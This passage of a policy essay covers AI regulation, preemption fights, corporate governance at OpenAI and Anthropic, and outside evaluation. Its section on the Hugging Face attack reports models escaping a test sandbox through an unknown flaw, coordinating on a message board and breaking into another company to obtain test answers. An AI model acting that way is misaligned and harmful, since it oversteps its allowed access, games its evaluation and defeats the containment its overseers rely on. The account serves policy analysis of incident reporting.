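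Zvi supports the principles but doubts that they would have much effect. The major laboratories already test their models, and he thinks a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. The effect would also depend largely on who set the pass mark, because a developer could choose a standard that its next model already met.

### Banning

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

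The bill covers more than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that merely matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call that AGI. Developers would also struggle to predict when a model would meet this definition. Prosecutors who read "a broad range" generously might argue that some current models already meet it.

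Casar says the bill would also immediately halt certain other abilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of people, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Amodei would let that work continue after a two- or three-month wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that when Amodei published his November principles, Casar replied that "Laws are better" than blog posts and again called for a ban.

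Some people at AI companies also want the ban. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The bill had little chance of passing the Republican Congress.

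### What early rules could cost

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, thinks inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he cites laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do it. He warns that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too hard.

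His example is a good one, but it concerns laws that apply to many companies, whereas frontier safety laws apply to very few. California and New York place most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even the compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is more than an ordinary start-up could afford. At the speed per chip that Scher and colleagues assume, a training run of that size takes about 28 million H100 hours, which would cost $56 million at $2 an hour.

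Mandatory testing would be much more expensive than disclosure, mainly because it would delay releases. If a new model would earn $500 million a month, a two-month review could cost its developer $1 billion, even if the testers charged little. Users would also wait longer for the model's benefits, which matters a great deal if the model can help find medicines.

Rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. When Amodei made his June proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. A revenue threshold spares start-ups but not a well-funded challenger that is about to cross it. The leading companies would also have more influence over the tests, and the standards might suit their methods. Publishing the tests and letting several approved organisations run them would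 reduce this problem, though publication would also help developers train their models to pass.

A rule can also give false comfort. When Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, a stricter bill by the senator who later wrote SB 53, he argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, so the public might wrongly believe that the technology was under control. AI regulators would also have to design tests for accidents that have never happened, without the decades of crash investigations that aviation regulators can learn from. Their tests will miss some dangers, but that is a better reason to keep revising the tests than to release models without them.

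David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has argued that fifty different state regimes would stifle innovation and threaten America's lead. How much a rule would help China depends on how long it would delay American companies. Writing a safety plan and a few incident reports would take almost no time. A 90-day wait between model generations could matter more. If the American lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues guessed, delaying the next American model by the full 90 days would halve it. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a company could continue other work during the wait. Amodei answers that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that chip controls can slow China down.

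### The fight over preemption

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, would spare companies from having to follow different AI rules in different states. Congress would decide what federal rules, if any, they must follow instead. In 2025, supporters of preemption tried to block state AI laws without creating any federal rules to replace them, and the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1.

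Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would give way where it conflicted with federal regulation. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

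No court had settled the question by the end of November. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's law, which was meant to take effect in 2026, but the state replaced it in May, before a judge ruled. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The administration may have got part of what it wanted without winning a case, although Colorado's governor had doubted the original law since he signed it.

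In March the White House asked Congress for a national AI standard. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that the proposed framework would let states enforce general laws on fraud and child protection, but that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". SB 53 and the RAISE Act both regulate AI development.

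Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, large frontier developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. The maximum penalty would have been $1 million per violation per day.

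Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objects to a three-year freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". That is a serious problem for a law that fixes its requirements in detail, but it would be less serious if a federal agency could update them during the freeze.

The November elections strengthened the states' side. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the pair's current bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws. The new version would also require more incident reporting, and audits of AI systems that help build new ones. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Amodei, like Trahan, wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

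Somebody would have to decide which laws are weaker. A state law requiring incident reports within three days would clearly be stricter than a federal law allowing fifteen. It would be harder to compare a state law requiring yearly inspections by the state's own inspectors with a federal law requiring private audits twice a year.

Democrats also can't pass most bills alone, because most need 60 votes in the Senate and Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. For now, SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January.

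### How the rules handled the attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox. Although nobody had told them to leave the sandbox, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected it to the outside, and used that flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test.

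| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | A second team finds that agents are using a message board |
| 5 July | The message board fails, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
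| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers publish their findings |
| 30 September | California's attorney general announces a subpoena |
| 16 November | He sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion by itself. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew OpenAI was involved. OpenAI then came forward voluntarily. It later admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

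SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

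KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not apply because it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena consider it an open question whether the law applied. They point out that OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether the models would attack a real company. Their reading fits the law's wording better, but they doubt that the attack showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, since it injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

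That judgment was reasonable in July, when outsiders knew little about the attack. In August they learned that hundreds of agents had cooperated in it, which makes it look considerably more dangerous. A developer has 15 days to decide whether its own incident is serious enough to report, and often it can't tell without an investigation. Arnold and Llerena would therefore require developers to report unexpected behaviour and security failures even when nobody has been hurt.

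SB 53 also makes large developers send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI's summaries might have mentioned the warnings of May and June, but the public can't check because the California Legislature exempted these summaries from the state's public records law.

The European Union's rules apply to models that a company has put on the European market, but an unreleased model ran 95% of the agents. The rest presumably used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, so OpenAI may have had to send the EU a report about that model. Even if so, the Commission could not have fined the company before 2 August.

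The deadlines would have been easy to meet. OpenAI took about a week after the attack to work out what had happened, and announced it roughly three days later. Those three days are well within California's 15-day limit and close to New York's 72-hour limit. If the deadlines had run from 26 May, when a team first saw agents on the internet, the announcement would have been 41 days late in California and 53 days late in New York. A deadline therefore does little good unless the law also requires companies to investigate early warnings.

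OpenAI investigated itself and invited three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to take part. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) credits OpenAI for this but describes severe limits. The three researchers had six days to examine more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message board entries, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse this material. OpenAI let them study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warning, and did not give them access to the unreleased model.

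The investigators still learned a lot, including that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they could see, which gave it more control than any airline has over a crash investigation.

Public officials got involved later. Members of Congress demanded important records with little success, according to Mission Local. California Attorney General Bonta had the legal power to compel disclosure, and his subpoena also covered other incidents involving OpenAI's models. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that when he announced the lawsuit, Bonta blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety and called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

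OpenAI chose to shut down the unreleased model and pause some training. Bonta's suit for public nuisance and unfair business practices may yet lead to a court order. Both claims are old and general, and California could have brought them without a law on frontier AI.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor such models for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have covered the escape to the internet in May, when OpenAI still had time to prevent the attack. Newsom has since signed an executive order on AI oversight and two bills to strengthen safeguards, according to CBS News' *California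 attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

Amodei's November principles would have done more, by requiring OpenAI to assess the unreleased model before using it internally and allowing officials to order it to stop the tests. But officials would have needed to know about the warnings in May, which OpenAI itself had not understood. An evaluator already working inside the company might have understood them.

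### Evidence that a rule binds

A rule binds developers if it makes them do something expensive that they would not otherwise have done. Publishing a safety plan is weak evidence that California's SB 53 binds, since the leading companies had published plans before the law required them. A fine for hiding an incident would be better evidence, especially if the state learned of the incident from an employee or a victim and other developers then began reporting more of their own incidents.

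The number of reports alone could mislead. If California received none next year, developers might have had no serious incidents, or they might have decided that none of their incidents met the definition. An auditor with access to the companies' security logs could find out which by checking a sample of the incidents the companies chose not to report.

The Accord will provide some evidence soon. Hiring an auditor by 31 December would show only that a company can meet an easy deadline. The evidence would be much stronger if the auditor publicly reported a serious fault and the company held back a profitable model until the auditor agreed that the fault was fixed. If the company replaced the auditor instead, the Accord would have failed.

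The grounding of the 737 MAX is the standard for judging a power to block AI models. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, although it was Boeing's best-selling plane and Airbus kept delivering a rival. A regulator with equivalent power over AI would take a leading model off the market while its competitors stayed on sale, and keep it off until independent tests showed that it was safe. The FAA acted only after 346 people had died, whereas an AI regulator would have to act on a test result, while the developer insisted that nobody had been hurt.

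## Whether companies can be held to their own promises

The best argument for letting AI companies govern themselves is that their own staff may be the only people in a position to notice what their systems do, as was the case when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May 2026. A chief executive can also halt a training run in an afternoon, while a law may take years to pass. And a company can write a mission into its charter and give someone other than its investors the power to enforce it.

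Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead to make choices that fitted its mission. But in a passage that Zvi quotes, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

OpenAI and Anthropic both raise money from investors who want profits, but let other people decide how much profit to sacrifice for humanity's benefit. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call these people "self-appointed mission guardians" and find only one earlier example, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Its owner, Unilever, avoided this a year later by selling the Israeli business to a local company.

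### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it set up a company to raise money, but the charity's board kept control and owed its duty to the mission, not to investors.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nobody seriously disputed its power to do so. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

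The charter allowed the directors to dismiss Altman, but they could not force anyone to keep working for them. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so they had a financial reason to want the crisis over. The directors made things worse by barely explaining their decision. Some of them gave more detail in 2026, when they testified that Altman had misled them (Fortune, 2026).

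### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's investors wanted ordinary shares, and at first the company planned to end the charity's control. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it works. Both officials supervise charities. In October 2025 they let a different plan go ahead. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26% of a new company, OpenAI Group, and the right to appoint its directors. The attorneys general also obtained several conditions:

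- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not investors' returns.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the company from releasing a model.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of major changes to its governance.

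These terms are strong on paper, and a public official can take OpenAI to court over them. Their weakness is the overlap between the two boards. When the restructuring took effect, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter was also a director of the company, including Altman. The Foundation is supposed to overrule the company if it puts profit before safety, but nearly all the people who would have to do that would be overruling their own decision.

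### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024 to enforce its original mission. He alleged that Altman and Greg Brockman had taken his money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours to reject his claims. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jurors found he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it.

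The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also didn't reach the claim that Microsoft had helped, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but an appeal looks difficult because the dispute over timing was factual and Gonzalez Rogers said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", as The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

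A donor who waits until a charity has obviously drifted from its mission can lose the right to complain about it. The attorneys general are in a better position, but they had already accepted the restructuring.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI Group now is, and has never been a charity. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

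Public benefit corporation status mainly permits directors to put the public benefit ahead of shareholders' profit, rather than requiring them to. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run it. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused, but they could also have accepted, because Delaware law protects almost any informed, disinterested decision about how to balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit.

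People who are supposed to benefit from the mission can't sue to enforce it. In the hospital example, the patients' families could claim damages for the deaths, but they couldn't ask a court to find that the company had neglected humanity. Only stockholders can do that, and they need 2% of the shares in an unlisted company, but $2 million worth is enough in a listed one. At Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, 2% would have been $35 billion. The listing therefore allowed many more investors to sue over the mission, though most of them probably wouldn't want less profit.

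Anthropic's more unusual safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove directors. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, according to Kingston, a business ethics scholar who tracks the trust on a web forum. According to loops (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, one of the trust's four directors resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, with Amodei, as chief executive, holding the deciding vote in a tie. The trustees may have had good reasons for the delay, but for about five months they left their main power partly unused while Anthropic was preparing to sell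 shares and deciding how fast to build its next models.

### What the listing changed

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a second centre of power. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders decide by majority how to vote it. If they can't agree, the share generally follows the votes of ordinary stockholders.

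The founders' share was added late. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares Anthropic's seven drafts and finds that the first had no founders' share and left control with the trust. The share has no expiry date, but it can lapse. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the share without payment.

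Anthropic says the trust will elect most of the board, but HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust picks only three of the seven directors by itself. The stockholders, among whom the founders have a majority, pick another three. The trust nominates the seventh with the consent of the board's nominating committee. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic has used an exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. In practice, neither the trust nor the founders can fill a majority of the seats without the other's cooperation.

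The trust can also lose its power altogether. Before the listing, a large enough majority of stockholders could dissolve it and remove its directors. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" in a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, and they approve of it because they expect it to stop the trustees from "doing too much". Someone who worries more about AI than about investors will see it as the main flaw, since the trustees would most need to take drastic action when stockholders strongly opposed it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

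The founders' share does protect Anthropic from investors who want it to cut safety spending. It protects nobody from the founders.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general | Can enforce charity law and the 2025 conditions | No similar power, because Anthropic isn't a charity |
| Mission guardians | The Foundation appoints the directors and can block a release | The trust elects three directors and needs consent for a fourth |
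| Founders | No special vote | 50.1% of ordinary votes |
| Other stockholders | Can sue over the mission with 2% of the shares | Can sue with $2 million of shares |
| Employees | No formal power, but reversed the 2023 dismissal | Can overrule the trust together with the founders |
| Users and the public | Can't enforce the mission | Can't enforce the mission |

Stockholders of either company can also sue directors who fail to oversee it properly, though Petrin considers directors' duties over AI unsettled.

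### How a safety framework works

Charters are too general for an engineer to use in deciding whether to release a model, so frontier developers also publish safety frameworks. Each framework names a dangerous ability, a way to test for it, and the safeguards a model with that ability must have.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a company can apply its own safety threshold. The threshold for stricter safeguards was the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or similar weapon. In one test, Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire such a weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic wasn't sure that Opus 4 crossed the threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the stricter safeguards, adding filters that block dangerous answers and tightening security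 to stop anyone from stealing the model.

An early research version of the filters increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24%, and filters sometimes refuse legitimate requests from biologists. But Anthropic also made its own security standard easier to meet. Days before the release, it revised the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. A company that sets the threshold, runs the test and chooses the safeguard can change any of them when a deadline approaches.

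### A promise dropped and a promise kept

In its first framework, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, replaced this with a much narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic both considers the risk of catastrophe serious and believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

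Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while rivals pressed ahead. His reasoning is sound in the two-developer game, where racing is usually the best response to a rival that races. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made its pledge to stop in 2023. Such a pledge is most useful when the company would lose a lot by stopping, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge as that time approached.

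OpenAI's framework has had a similar exception since April 2025. It allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change and keeps its own more protective than the rival's.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have prevented the revision. Its rules require the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, and neither stopped this one. California's SB 53 wouldn't have stopped it either, because the law only requires a developer that weakens its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

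In the same week, Anthropic kept another promise despite considerable harm to its business. The Pentagon, which had given it a contract worth up to $200 million, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Donald Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic went to court instead of giving way.

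One reason for the difference may be how easily outsiders could spot a breach. Anthropic had named two uses, and breaking that promise would have meant openly permitting them. The promise to pause depended on Anthropic's own judgment of whether safety procedures had fallen behind, so the company could have gradually abandoned it without an obvious violation. To its credit, Anthropic changed the text of the promise instead.

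Mowshowitz concluded from the share filing that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later the company announced the delay to its next model. That was more than it had told investors it would do, but it can still reverse the delay because it had promised them nothing.

### Scoring the promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, on matters such as outside testing and the security of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, broke each commitment into specific items and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%.

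The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some probably had better security than their scores suggest, because the method counts only what they made public and a careful company may not want to disclose its security measures. For the same reason, a company could score well by publishing policies that its staff ignore. Checking whether staff follow the policies requires someone with access inside the company.

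### Evaluators with a desk

Amodei promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators with employee-like access would help assess how Anthropic trains its models, as well as the finished products. On 15 October Anthropic said that six people from METR had started. They have company computers, office space and access to internal tools, and staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. METR had less access when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025. Its private evidence then came from documents the company had agreed to share, written answers, and interviews with key employees, so it had to know what to ask for.

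METR can publish its own findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication but can remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

These terms required some negotiation. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any limits on access.

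METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Withholding customer data is easy to justify, but the other two exclusions could matter. A company's lawyers get involved after a serious incident, so the most revealing account of it may be privileged. It is also hard to assess how a company trains a model without knowing how the model is built. Zvi praises Anthropic's commitment but thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which made a similar one, has given the full access it promised.

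Anthropic's worry about security is reasonable, because an organisation that holds several developers' secrets would be a tempting target. METR disclosed two security incidents this year, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

Other evaluators get much less than METR:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Who |
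|---|---|---|---|
| First | One narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can remove some information | Nobody named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | As in the second tier | METR |

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face.

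Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR can publish what it finds, whereas bank examiners normally have to keep their findings secret. But examiners, unlike METR, can order changes, and a bank can't choose or remove them. METR probably has enough money, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, but it is vulnerable because Anthropic can end its access. That gives METR researchers who want to keep studying the most advanced models a reason to go easy on the company. The White House Accord's outside auditors may have the same problem.

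### Employees who speak up

Employees already have the access that evaluators want, so a company that breaks a promise has to rely on their silence. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. After journalists published the documents, Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause, and OpenAI released former employees from it.

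California's SB 53 now bans frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority to investigate. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports and give her monthly updates on hers. If she wins a lawsuit for retaliation, the company pays her legal fees.

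SB 53's whistleblower protection has large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't cover contractors or people who go to the press. If a programmer on another team had noticed in May that OpenAI's agents were on the internet and told the attorney general, the law might not have protected her, though a member of the safety team who sent the same message would have had a better case.

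The danger must also be large enough to meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly wanted to warn the Canadian authorities about the Tumbler Ridge killer feared a shooting, which would probably have fallen short of that. California's general whistleblower law might have helped them, but it mainly protects people who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, and it isn't clear that OpenAI's silence was illegal.

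Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, and they protect contractors as well as employees. In the United States, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would also protect contractors, and would cover reports of serious dangers even where no law forbids them. People who resign to speak publicly need less protection from dismissal, but they can no longer see what happens inside the company.

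### Promises that management can't take back

The clearest proof that a promise binds a company would be someone using a power against the chief executive's wishes and keeping that power afterwards. For example, Kolter's committee might stop OpenAI from releasing a finished model that Altman wanted to sell. Investors would complain, and some staff might threaten to leave, as they did in 2023. If OpenAI held the model back until it passed the committee's tests, and Kolter was still in his post a year later, the 2025 conditions would have achieved something the old charter could not.

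At Anthropic, the equivalent would be for the trust to replace a director over a safety dispute without the founders and employees overruling it. A smaller test could come sooner, because METR will probably find something that Anthropic would prefer to keep quiet. If METR publishes it and its six staff keep their access, other developers will find it harder to argue that such access is unworkable.

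Companies can show that they are serious about their promises before a crisis. Anthropic can currently drop its 14-day wait between model generations whenever it likes. It could make the wait binding by signing an enforceable agreement with California's attorney general, much as OpenAI did over its restructuring. It would then need the state's consent to shorten the wait, even if a rival were about to overtake it.

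## What public pressure has changed

METR depends on Anthropic for access, but Anthropic itself needs engineers, customers, investors, landowners, electricity suppliers and governments that grant it permission. Campaigners who want AI companies to slow down hope to make some of these groups withhold what the companies need.

In 1973 the American political scientist Gene Sharp argued that even a dictator relies on people who staff his offices and pay taxes, and that these people can stop. Opponents of AI can apply this argument without taking over a company, by denying it something it can't easily replace. This is difficult when several rich companies are competing to build the same thing.

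Organisers also hope to unite people who dislike AI for different reasons. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* describes a London march in February 2026 where Maxime Fournes, who runs the campaign group PauseAI, listed the crowd's concerns, from safety to labour and art. He said the marchers had all come to the same conclusion: "slow down".

### Staff

Employees have forced AI companies to change course. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, and the head of its cloud business reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. But the Pentagon found other contractors, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. OpenAI's staff showed even more power in 2023 by threatening to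 leave, but they used it to get Sam Altman reinstated.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the petition of July 2026, was far larger than earlier protests by AI researchers over safety. The Hill reported that a 2024 letter asking companies to let staff speak openly about risks had 13 signatories, six of them anonymous. The petition had 1,134 on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 by early August.

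The open letter from frontier lab employees made a mild request. Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked the government to prepare ways of slowing AI, not to slow it now, so people could sign even if they thought it was too early to act. The signatories didn't threaten to stop work if the government refused. Some of them, including Amodei, were people whom staff would normally pressure.

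OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the petition. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works elsewhere, wanted the companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pre-training at Anthropic, announced that he had left the company. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives". Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that Coxon gave up stock options that would have vested two months later.

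According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, and that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build superintelligence. He didn't call the safety work fake. He told NBC that people who stay to change a company from within end up keeping the race going, according to Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026). Yeni Safak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he also urged other workers to "call for different conditions".

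Coxon had joined Anthropic only that summer, which made him easier to replace. His posts mattered more than his departure because his former colleagues publicly agreed with them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

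In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) thinks such replies explain why Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for the safety researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. paddo argued the same day that this agreement had changed nothing, since Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary and Amodei wanted to keep building. It was too early to judge its effect. Anthropic has since let in METR's staff and delayed its next model, although Coxon may have had little to do with either.

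### Streets

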